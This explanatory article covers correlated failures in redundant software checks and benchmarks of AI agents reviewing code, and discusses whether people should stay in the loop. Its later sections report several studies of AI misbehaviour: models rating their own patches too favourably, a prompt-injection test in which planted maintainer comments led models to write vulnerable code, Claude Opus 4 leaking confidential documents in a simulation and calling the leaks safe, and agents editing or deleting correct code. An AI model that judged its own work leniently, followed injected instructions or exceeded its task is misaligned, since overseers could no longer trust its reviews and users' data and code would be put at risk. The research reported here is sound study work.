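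In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the argument to finding faults in one program instead of writing programs, which is much closer to code review. Their difficulty function gives the chance that a procedure, such as testing or static analysis, fails to find a particular fault. They proved that when the same procedure is applied twice, the chance of missing a fault both times is at least as high as it would be if the misses were independent, and equal only if every fault is equally hard to find. Two different procedures do better than independence if the covariance between their difficulty functions is negative, and worse if it is positive. They conceded that better-than-independent results may be unlikely for separately written programs, but considered them more plausible for fault detection,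 since two procedures can target different kinds of fault.

They also distinguished the number of faults a check finds from the reliability it adds, because some faults cause many more failures than others. In the shop's example, suppose the outside-knowledge defects are only 30% of the defects but cause half of all failures. The two reading agents then leave 32.5% of the failures, compared with 19.9% of the defects. The reading agent and the trial run leave 6% of the failures. For a team that cares about how often customers hit a bug, the second reading agent helps even less than the defect count suggested.

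### Twenty-seven students and a launch decision

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether real programs fail together. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote their own version of the same Pascal program without discussing it with one another. The program reads simulated radar points, checks them against fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the expected outputs, and a program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests.

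Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared all 241 output values from each run with those of a trusted reference program. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, there would have been about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

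Some of the shared faults came from plausible shortcuts. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, but the program compared numbers with limited precision, so borderline cases came out wrong. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, programs from different universities had faults in common, so being taught together does not explain them.

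About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also hypothesized that compilers and tests tend to remove the unusual slips that only one person makes, which leaves a larger proportion of common misconceptions. They did not establish this second hypothesis. If it is true, then because CI has already removed many of the easy faults by the time a reviewing agent sees a change, the remaining faults may be the kind that the agent shares with the implementer.

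Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result, which came from one application with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Some of its proponents still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

### The same specification, forty years later

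In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification, the fifteen examples and a function for comparing numbers to agents built on 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on one million random inputs.

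More than half of the admitted programs, 27, never failed, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. That is about four times the expected number, compared with about ten times in Knight and Leveson's study, but the two ratios are hard to compare because each depends on how the failures are spread among the programs.

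Most of the joint failures involved the same geometry problem and were concentrated in two of the fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three points, spaced apart in the data, fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has radius 5 but the circumcircle has radius 13, so a program with this mistake reports that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6, although they do. The two circles are the same when the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, so the faulty program can look correct if it is checked on only a few such triangles.

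Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports this for two conditions on angles, where the specification allows two readings that give different answers at limited precision. The explanation seems to fit the circle mistake poorly, since they call it incorrect and it follows from a wrong formula rather than an ambiguous sentence.

Using different languages or agent systems did not prevent the shared failures. Ron and colleagues could compare failure patterns for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Failures also matched exactly in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different agent systems, such as Claude Code and Gemini, and in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same system. These percentages cover only pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

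### How voting can help when failures are shared

Ron and colleagues also tested whether redundancy was useful. They formed all 17,296 groups of three from the 48 programs and let each group vote. A single program failed on 387.44 inputs on average, and a voting triple on 130.99. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. This improvement is compatible with the finding that the programs don't fail independently.

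A triple gives a wrong answer when at least two of its members fail on the same input. If only one fails, the other two outvote it. Failures in a single member were very common in this experiment. The 48 programs failed about 18,600 times in total, and one program accounted for 10,469 of those failures. In any triple that included this program, the other two members outvoted most of its failures, and no triple failed more than 419 times.

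Voting cannot remove failures that two members of a triple share. Of the triples, 11,844 never failed, so the remaining 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each to produce the overall average, just below the maximum of 419. The failing triples therefore have nearly the same number of failures, as one would expect if each contained at least two programs with the same fault. Voting cut failures to a third. If the programs had been just as reliable but had failed independently, voting would have cut failures more than a thousandfold, to about 0.3 per million for an average triple.

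A second or third check can be worthwhile even though it catches far fewer defects than multiplying the miss rates would predict. In the shop's example, the second reading agent still caught 111 defects that the first had missed. But the shop would be wrong to treat the 9.6% as the remaining risk and relax other safeguards because of it.

The experiment used a single specification, which has been in print since the 1980s and may be in the models' training data, along with discussion of how people got it wrong. Ron and colleagues also kept only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, and they acknowledge that another run would probably change the exact counts. None of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so a team that had known this in advance could have used one of them alone instead of voting.

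### Do different models make different mistakes?

A single specification might be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured joint failures on 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages under three prompt styles, with five attempts for each combination. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had kept only programs that passed an initial screen.

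The method compares two solutions at a time. If one fails F_i out of T tests and the other fails F_j, they would be expected to share F_i × F_j / T failures if their failures were independent. Two solutions that each fail 4 out of 10 tests would therefore be expected to share 1.6 failures. If they fail the same 4, they share 2.4 more than expected, a difference of three standard deviations. Because the calculation accounts for how many tests each solution fails, two solutions do not count as correlated merely because both fail many tests.

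On ordinary inputs, pairs shared an average of about two standard deviations more failures than they would if failures were independent, and the excess was significant for 65.9% of pairs. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the average excess rose to 3.39 standard deviations, and it was significant for 71.8% of pairs.

These figures do not show that the models are similar, because the calculation treats every test within a group as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that unequal difficulty alone would make programmers working independently fail on the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this, and analysed edge cases separately to reduce the effect. Comparing pairs of solutions from the same model with pairs from different models is more informative, since both kinds of pair are run on the same tests. Solutions from the same model shared more failures,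 especially on edge cases. The choice of model affected shared failures much more than the choice of language did, and prompt style had almost no effect. Asking for an unconventional solution barely changed which tests it failed.

They also measured how much of the benefit of voting remained. A perfect score of 1 would mean that the vote gained as much as it would have if the failures had been independent.

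| Versions in the vote | Share of the possible gain, all groups | Same model only | At least two models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Five | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Mixing models clearly beat asking one model repeatedly, but it achieved less than half of the possible gain. The gain also depended on which models were mixed. Three-version votes drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain. But no combination solved more problems than the best single model, GPT-OSS. Its reliability was 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the strongest pair.

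Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 partly wrong solutions by hand. On one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its cells were arranged. The same misconception can appear as different test failures, so comparing failed tests may understate how much two models have in common. The models, which included GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or already dated when the study appeared, and newer ones may share fewer faults or different ones.

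The pattern also appears outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions and on a task that matched résumés to jobs. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On one question set the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On the other it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7%.

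Models from the same company agreed more on their errors in both question sets, but a model from another company was not necessarily a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

They also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after allowing for company and, where they knew it, architecture. The shop's example shows what this could mean for review if both reading agents improve until they catch every visible defect but still miss 80% of the outside-knowledge defects. Each agent would then miss 24% of all defects instead of 31%. Together they would miss 19.2%, only slightly less than the earlier 19.9%, because nearly all the joint misses were outside-knowledge defects to begin with. The second agent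 would add about five percentage points to the share of defects caught, down from 11.

### From two authors to an author and a reviewer

Kim and colleagues came closest to a review when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model gave credit for a wrong answer whenever it had chosen the same one, so it overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company or family. It also marked correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong, so it underrated more accurate models. In a blocking check, these errors would be false passes and false blocks.

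Whether a defect gets past both models depends on whether they make the same mistake, not just on whether both err. If the reviewer of the loyalty change repeats the implementer's mistake of treating `round` as always rounding halves up, it approves the change. If it makes a different mistake, such as treating `round` as always rounding halves down, it objects for the wrong reason but still exposes a real bug.

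But marking against an answer key is much simpler than reviewing a change. In the other experiments, Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues, and Nogueira and colleagues gave several authors the same task and counted how often their programs failed together. None of them had a reviewer check the code for defects.

A reviewer has the finished code, which the author lacked. An agent that would write the circumcircle formula itself might notice the mismatch when it sees the formula next to a requirement that the points fit inside a circle. The overlap between programs would then overstate the overlap between author and reviewer. A fluent description of the change might also lead the agent to accept a formula that it would not have chosen, and then the overlap between programs would understate the problem.

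In Littlewood and colleagues' model, a check's overall miss rate depends partly on who wrote the program. Each possible fault has its own probability of being present before any check begins, and the miss rate is an average weighted by those probabilities, which change with the author. The shop's reading agent misses 31% of defects when 30% of them require outside knowledge. If only 10% of another implementer's defects were of that kind, the same agent would miss 17% of all that implementer's defects. If 60% were, it would miss 52%.

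When an author and a reviewer share a blind spot, more of the author's defects are ones that the reviewer tends to miss. A miss rate measured on bugs that people wrote could therefore be too low for an agent that shares the reviewer's blind spots, even if it is accurate for the people's bugs. To test this, an experimenter would have the agent's own model and a different model each review defects that the agent introduced and defects from other authors. Without the defects from other authors, a high miss rate in same-model review might only mean that the reviewer is weak or the defects are hard.

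## Benchmarks built from real bugs: what agents catch and human reviewers miss

The online shop's miss rates are hypothetical. To measure real ones, researchers need changes that contain a known defect. Established projects have plenty, because people have found and fixed bugs in them. Several recent benchmarks give such changes to reviewing agents without mentioning the defect. In the best results, agents find between a third and almost three quarters of the known bugs, depending on the model, the tools it can use and what counts as finding a bug.

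### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench, which has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large proprietary repositories at one company. In half of the open-source tasks, a person pointed out the bug during review and the author fixed it before merging. In the other half, people found the bug only after the change had merged.

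To collect bugs caught before merging, Yang and colleagues started with 1.4 million review threads. They discarded comments by bots, comments on files other than source code, and comments that developers had rejected. They then sampled 90 threads per project and had a language model remove remarks about style, naming and anything else that wasn't a bug, which left 865 bugs. In these tasks, the agent reviews the code as it stood when the human reviewer commented.

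Bugs found after merging are harder to collect, because the bug report is separate from the change that caused the bug. Suppose a customer complains that €25 earns only two points, and a developer fixes the line that calls `round`. Version-control software can show which earlier commit last changed that line, and that commit can be traced to the loyalty pull request. This method, called SZZ, wrongly blames the reformatting if someone reformatted the line after the bug was introduced. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether the blamed lines introduced each bug. After also screening out vague bug reports, they had 689 pairs of fix and cause, and they sampled 500 tasks from each group.

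In a manual check of 40 of the collected bugs, 37 were judged to be concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected with the available context. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 80% to 97%. The filtering may also have made the benchmark somewhat easy for models, since it removed bugs that Opus 4.8 could not connect to the blamed lines.

Bugs found after merging are the most direct evidence of what people miss. They got past the project's tests and any human review, so an agent that finds one would have improved on those checks. Finding a bug that was caught before merging shows only that the agent can repeat what a person already did. However, Yang and colleagues don't describe checking that anyone reviewed the faulty changes, so some of the bugs found later may have been merged without human review.

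### What the agents found

An agent ranks its findings by severity and scores a hit if the known bug is among the first five. The table shows results for five of the ten models on the open-source tasks. The last three columns are averages over the two groups of bugs.

| Model | Caught before merging | Found after merging | Average | Average, first finding only | Findings per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
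| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42.3% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 38.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 36.6% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36.2% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 44.1% | 29.9% | 3.1 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the rise from 47.7% to 71.9% between Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Opus 5, from July. Much of that rise comes from longer reviews. Opus 5 made about six findings per review, whereas Opus 4.6 made only about two and so rarely used all five places. If only the first finding counts, the improvement shrinks from 24 percentage points to six. That comparison is slightly unfair to Opus 5, because a change can contain several real bugs and the known one may not be the most serious.

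A blocking check may act only on the most severe findings, as Cloudflare's does, so Opus 5's recall in that role could be well below 71.9%.

An Opus 5 review cost $2.97 on average and took just under ten minutes. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, found 78% as many bugs for 21% of the price. Luna's recall rose from about 36% at the lowest reasoning setting to 57% at the highest, which cost 23 times as much. Asking for a more comprehensive review raised GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by about five points at a similar cost, but had almost no effect on Opus 5, which already wrote long reviews.

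On the proprietary repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5% (apparently percentage points, since Yang and colleagues report other differences that way). Part of the reason is that only 22.8% of the bugs in the proprietary tasks are visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source ones, so a reviewer more often has to know how the rest of the system works. Adjusting for this difference closes only a fifth of the gap. The proprietary repositories are also much larger, with over 100,000 source files each against an average of about 3,000 for the open-source ones, and they may require specialist knowledge that the models lack.

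Another possibility is that models did well on the open-source tasks partly because the projects were in their training data. Restricting access to project history and the internet could not remove what a model had already learned, which may include the eventual fix. The proprietary code was not in the training data, so a company with a private codebase would probably get results closer to the lower figures.

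### Which bugs get past them

Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to study what makes a bug hard to find. The method estimates how each factor changes the odds of detection while holding the others constant. The odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it, so a 60% chance of finding it means odds of 1.5.

The size of the change was one of the strongest factors. An increase of one standard deviation in size, on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds of detection by 0.591, which would lower a 60% chance to 47%. Detection was also less likely in changes that mixed source code with other kinds of file, such as tests and configuration, and in pull requests meant to fix a bug, perhaps because the agent concentrates on whether the fix works and overlooks what else it breaks. Repository size had no significant effect. Neither did programming language, though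 all five languages in the benchmark are popular.

Visibility had the largest effect. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high when the diff alone was enough to reveal the bug as when the reviewer needed other files, project knowledge or a test run. For an otherwise similar bug, that would raise a 50% chance of detection to 72%. The shop's example has the same distinction between visible and outside-knowledge defects, but its invented contrast is more extreme. Agents also found severe bugs more often than minor ones, and were especially bad at finding usability bugs, which make software confusing or awkward without making its output wrong. These are associations in existing data, and some unmeasured property of the changes could account for part of them.

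Run records for the six strongest models show that the agent opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported something about that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The most common failure, in about 24% of runs, was commenting on the file but missing the bug. Opening the file is easy because the change under review introduced the bug, so the diff normally lists the faulty file. The 95.6% figure doesn't show whether agents find the other files they need to recognise the bug.

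Yang and colleagues also read 20 tasks on which the agents' results differed. In one, from the browser-automation project Selenium, a condition in the code did not do what the author intended. A comment beside it and the pull request's description both presented the intended behavior as the actual behavior, and every model endorsed the faulty condition.

In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 used an existing, defective line as the standard for checking other parts of the file. At the shop, an agent could similarly treat `round` in the loyalty code as the shop's rounding rule and flag the invoice module for rounding differently. If the implementer acted on that objection, the error would spread to the invoice module.

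Some agents avoided this problem by running the code, though agents rarely took this step. On a task from the video downloader yt-dlp, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on some of them and reported that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tried. On a task from GitExtensions, a graphical tool for managing code, it installed the development kit and built a small test project, which proved that the published program would lack a file it needed. An author's mistaken claim cannot mislead a reviewer in the same way once the reviewer has seen the program produce the wrong result.

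### How the agents compare with people

According to Yang and colleagues, people alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent, Opus 5, catches 71.9% alone, and the two together would catch 82.1%. People score 50% whatever their actual skill, because half of the tasks contain bugs that people caught before merging and half contain bugs that they missed. The combined figure counts all of the first half plus the 64.2% of the second half that Opus 5 catches.

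In a footnote, Yang and colleagues defend the even split by reporting that they came across nearly equal numbers of the two kinds while building the benchmark, 49.7% and 50.3%. They do not explain how they counted. Their final lists contain 865 bugs caught before merging and 689 found afterwards, a split of 56% to 44%, and those totals depend on how many items they sampled from each project. No count of this kind includes bugs that nobody has reported yet. With a different split, the comparison can come out the other way:

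| Share of known bugs that people catch before merging | Best agent alone | People and agent together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 80% | 76.5% | 92.8% |

Human reviewers outperform the best agent in a project where they catch more than about 76% of the known bugs before merging. The agent's recall for each group of bugs doesn't depend on this share, and it is more useful to a team deciding what to do. If the projects had replaced their human reviewers with Opus 5, they would have caught about 321 of the 500 bugs that reached the main code, but missed about 102 of the 500 that people had stopped. If they had added Opus 5 and kept the human reviewers, they would have caught those 321 as well as all 500 that people had stopped, provided that the people went on reviewing as before.

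The agent was also more likely to miss bugs that people had missed, as the theory of redundant checks would predict. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that people caught and 35.8% of those they missed. In the balanced sample, both missed 17.9% of the bugs, compared with the 14.1% expected if their misses were independent. Some bugs may be hard for everyone, but the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, so the benchmark can't establish how much of the overlap comes from shared difficulty.

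Yang and colleagues report that people are better at catching maintainability problems, while agents are better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems such as crashes. Here, too, the way the bugs were collected may explain some of the difference. A reviewer who notices convoluted code says so in a comment, but if the reviewer misses it, users are unlikely to report it, so it never enters the list of human misses. A crash that gets through does lead to a report. This makes people look better on maintainability and worse on crashes than they are.

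The estimate for people and agents together assumes that a person reviews just as thoroughly after seeing the agent's findings, but an experiment that Yang and colleagues cite contradicts this. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 experienced developers review short Python and Java programs of 75 to 528 lines, into which the researchers had planted 48 problems. For each program, some developers worked unaided, some started from a GPT-4 review, and some started from a review that listed every planted problem and that they believed a model had written.

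Developers who started from the GPT-4 review reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for those who worked unaided, but both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems. The GPT-4 reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers added very few themselves. They mostly commented on the places GPT-4 had flagged, while unaided developers commented on a wider range of places and differed more from one another. The extra issues were mostly minor, and independent developers rated the planted problems as more severe. The automated reviews didn't save time, even when they listed every problem, because people still had to check each comment against the code.

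GPT-4 is now very old, and a model that finds most serious bugs would give reviewers a better list to start from. Most of the planted problems were also quality issues such as duplicated code, not functional errors. But the narrowing of attention is a human tendency, so better models may not fix it. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments. A team that wants the full benefit of two reviewers has good reason to try this, though most products post the agent's comments as soon as they are ready.

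### What recall on known bugs leaves out

Every CRBugBench task contains a bug, so an agent that objected to every change in the benchmark would never block one wrongly. The benchmark measures only whether the agent's findings include one known bug. Opus 5 makes about six findings per review, and the others may be real bugs, trivial remarks or mistakes. If a team let any finding block a merge, an agent that produces this many might block nearly every change, and the benchmark can't be used to estimate how many of those blocks would be wrong.

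*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of agents that repair violations of coding rules, includes five pull requests with nothing to fix. When the researchers told agents to review and fix these pull requests, the agents usually changed the code anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 64% of its 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1 made needless edits in 80% of its runs and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When the agents instead worked from the results of an external checker, which reported no violations, they left the code alone every time. Five pull requests are a very small sample, and an instruction to fix a change implies that something is wrong with it, so a neutral request for a verdict might produce fewer errors. Even so, these agents do not reliably recognise correct code.

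CRBugBench also cannot show whether an agent is worse at reviewing its own model's code. The changes date from 2015 to 2026. Many predate coding agents, and Yang and colleagues don't separate model-written changes from human-written ones. The 64.2% may therefore be too high for code that Opus 5 itself wrote.

### When the standard is different

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report much lower recall on similar bugs. They started from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of problems reported in Python projects, each with its fix. They kept only defects that they could trace to a single pull request that introduced them and that Claude Opus 4.5 judged a careful reviewer might have caught. On the 174 tasks they used, the best systems found about a third of the defects.

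Most of the difference from CRBugBench probably comes from the models. The strongest models tested on CR-Bench-v2 were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and they were given only the title, description and diff, with no tools to open other files or run code. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the defects in CR-Bench-v2 after revising its own reviews. In CRBugBench, where it did have tools, it found 33.4% of the bugs that had been discovered after merging. The scoring and the projects differ, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that CR-Bench-v2 is not a much harder test.

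Pereira and colleagues also measured what share of an agent's comments were useful, meaning that the comment either identified the known defect or made another valid point. Google's Gemini Code Assist did well on usefulness, at 78.0%, but found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged the product by whether its comments were sensible would not have noticed that it missed more than nine in ten of these defects. The usefulness scores are uncertain, since the three models used to grade the comments gave different overall levels. In the benchmark's first version, *CR-Bench* (2026), asking an agent to revise its review raised recall but added noise, whereas in the second version it improved both recall and usefulness.

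Other benchmarks judge agents against human review comments instead of confirmed bugs. Early ones scored an agent by how closely its wording matched the human comment, which works badly. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person and OpenAI's Codex both noticed that some code would crash on malformed input, but Codex's comment scored zero on a standard measure of shared phrases.

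Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, c-CRAB, scores reviews with tests instead of comparing their wording. They turned each of 234 human comments into a test that fails on the original change and passes once the code addresses the comment. A tool reviews the change, a separate coding agent revises the code based on that review, and the tool gets credit if the test then passes. Of the four tools evaluated, Anthropic's Claude Code passed the most tests, at 32.1%, and Codex the fewest, at 20.1%. Together, the four passed 41.5%.

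Human reviewers score 100% in c-CRAB only because the researchers derived every test from a human comment and discarded any comment that the coding agent could not act on. A test can also reject a valid comment because it suggests a different solution from the human reviewer's. In one pull request, a person and Claude Code both objected that a database field might be too short for its contents. The person wanted a different type of field, while Claude Code proposed a longer limit, and the test accepted only the person's choice. As a blocking check, Claude Code would have stopped that change for the right reason. That test inspects the text of the code without running it, as do four fifths of the tests in the benchmark. On the tests that do run the code, three of the four tools passed 38.1%.

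An agent's comments can be useful even when few of them match human comments. Zhang and colleagues examined 92 of the tools' comments by hand and judged 84% useful, though the sample came from only six pull requests. The tools wrote more than people about robustness and testing, and much less about design, documentation and maintainability, where the right answer often depends on a project's conventions.

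In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) compared human and automated reviews without an automatic score. They read 739 human comments from open-source projects, kept the 447 that asked for an improvement, and gave the same code to ChatGPT-4 Turbo. The model made the same recommendation in 10% of cases, or 23% if partial matches count. Well over half of the human comments asked for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, so the low match rate mostly doesn't reflect missed bugs.

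ChatGPT also made many comments that no person had made. Crupi and colleagues judged about 40% of a sample of 292 to be meaningful. One reported a plain bug that the human reviewers had missed. The code shortened two long lists of website domains, one for successful renewals and one for failures, but stored the shortened list of failures in the variable meant for the successes. The model was old and saw only one file at a time. Its comments agreed less with the human reviewers' when the researchers showed it more files, so more context would not necessarily have helped.

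| Study | What counts as a hit | Best single result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | The first five findings include a bug that people later fixed | 79.6% before merging, 64.2% after |
| Pereira and colleagues | Any comment identifies a bug that people fixed after merging | 33.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The review leads to code that passes a test based on a human comment | 32.1% |
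| Crupi and colleagues | The review recommends the same improvement as a human comment | 10%, or 23% with partial matches |

These percentages can't be used to rank the agents, because each row measures something different. The first two rows are the most useful to a team that wants a check to stop bugs. The last two are more relevant to what a team would lose if people stopped reviewing, including the comments on design and clarity that agents seldom make.

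### Whether a person should still decide

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can now take over code review because they can meet all its goals more cheaply than people can. He presents no new data. He also thinks that having people review code written by agents is a dead end, because the code looks plausible, the tests pass and close reading takes effort, so reviewers approve it without really checking. In his account, the queue grows and the checking gets worse as agents write more code.

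Monperrus's evidence that agents are capable enough comes largely from SWE-bench, where he reports that the best agents solve more than 80% of the tasks. But those agents are given a description of the problem they have to fix, whereas a reviewer has to notice the problem. In CR-Bench-v2, the best agents noticed only a third of the defects drawn from the same source, though they used weaker models. CRBugBench supports his claim better, because Opus 5 found most of the bugs that had got past the projects' existing safeguards.

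Monperrus accepts that an agent may silently approve a defective change, and that a model may miss the kind of security flaw it tends to write. He would require several independent agents to agree before a merge, and would use specialised models for security. Agreement helps only insofar as the agents miss different defects, and in the Selenium task they all missed the same one. He also calls agent reviews "deterministic", whereas Yang and colleagues list variation in agents' behavior as a threat to the validity of their results.

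Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports review without people only for narrow changes with minor consequences. For consequential changes, they want agents to widen the search for bugs and an accountable person to make the final decision. Two other studies, both of which used weaker models, also recommend keeping people involved. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that a model review every change and that a person, the "Review Responsible", decide which also need human review. Pereira and colleagues write that agents should "assist human reviewers, not gate merges".

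Low recall is a good reason to keep other reviewers, but not by itself a reason to stop an agent from blocking merges. Most projects let a failed test block a merge although their tests miss many bugs, because a failure usually means something is wrong. An agent that caught only a third of defects could likewise be a worthwhile blocking check if its objections were nearly always right. The case against letting it block depends on how often it blocks wrongly, which CRBugBench doesn't measure and CR-Bench-v2 addresses only indirectly, through the usefulness of comments.

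The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Yang and colleagues would let agents handle trivial changes alone. They disagree about the many changes in between, ordinary features and bug fixes, for which Monperrus considers an agent's approval sufficient. The evidence so far favors Yang and colleagues, since even the best agent missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught. But that evidence comes from projects whose reviewers had time to read the code. It doesn't show that people would catch as much with eight times as many changes to read, and someone who approves changes without reading them can be held accountable but provides little protection.

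Both positions also need a way to choose which changes a person should see. Monperrus would send a change to a person when an agent reports uncertainty or when the change crosses a set risk threshold. An agent's uncertainty doesn't help when every agent confidently accepts the author's mistaken description. Yang and colleagues recommend more careful review for large and mixed changes, which fits their finding that agents miss more bugs in them. But a rule based on size would have left the shop's one-line error to the agent alone.

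## Experiments on models that review their own code

Several experiments have tested whether models review their own code less well than other code. The results suggest that a model is too lenient when it reviews code in the same conversation where it wrote it. Starting a new session avoids much of this leniency, but the model still has whatever gaps in knowledge led to its mistakes.

### What "its own code" can mean

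Suppose the agent has just finished the online shop's loyalty change. The owner could ask it to check its work in the same conversation, so the model would receive the whole exchange as input, including its plan, the code and its claim that halves now round up. Or the owner could start a fresh session with the same model and supply only the task and the diff. In that session, the owner could also add "you wrote this code", which identifies the author without restoring the earlier conversation.

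Teaching slides from UT Austin give an example of each of the first two requests. In the same conversation, the user types "Review the change you just made. Did you miss anything?" For a fresh review, the user saves the diff to a file and starts a new session to review it and return only actionable findings.

Asking for a review in the same conversation is simple and often cheaper, because the provider can reuse its computation on the earlier text. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes an agent that works this way. After submitting a patch (a set of code edits), the agent automatically receives instructions to assume the patch is wrong and look for a concrete reason why it fails. This can repeat for up to three rounds. A reviewer that CI starts when a pull request opens would normally begin in a fresh session, so one change may go through both kinds of review.

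### One patch in three places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how much the setting matters. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. The researchers kept a patch the same and changed where it appeared:

- In the baseline format, a new conversation begins with a user's message that contains the patch and asks for a rating.
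- In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it within a single reply.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch appears in an earlier reply from the assistant, and the user then asks for a rating.

A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates the patch more favorably in either of the last two formats than in the baseline. Khullar and colleagues report results for ten models but name eleven, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. All are older than the strongest agents tested on CRBugBench.

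For the correctness test, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench problems. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be reasonably common and plausible. Each model rated its patches out of 10 for correctness, and the projects' own tests then determined which patches worked.

In the risk test, Khullar and colleagues planted unsafe instructions in the project files, disguised as comments from the project's maintainers. This kind of attack, which hides instructions in material the model reads, is called prompt injection. The instructions were for changes such as adding a database query that an attacker could hijack or an outside library without a fixed version. The researchers kept only the patches in which a model had followed the instruction and created a vulnerability, then asked the model to rate the security risk or decide whether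 to approve the change.

The models generally rated patches as more correct and less risky when the conversation presented the patches as their own. Every model showed this bias in at least one setting, but not in every one. Longer reasoning before the rating did not reliably reduce the bias. In the risk test, the bias showed no consistent change when the researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason.

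The bias also appeared outside code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes forwarded confidential documents to outsiders. When asked straight after the act, it rated some of these leaks 0 out of 10 for risk, but in a new conversation it rated the same leaks 9 or 10. Such extreme reversals were rare, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. In an earlier version of the research, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models that had been made to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

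### Why the ratings become less informative

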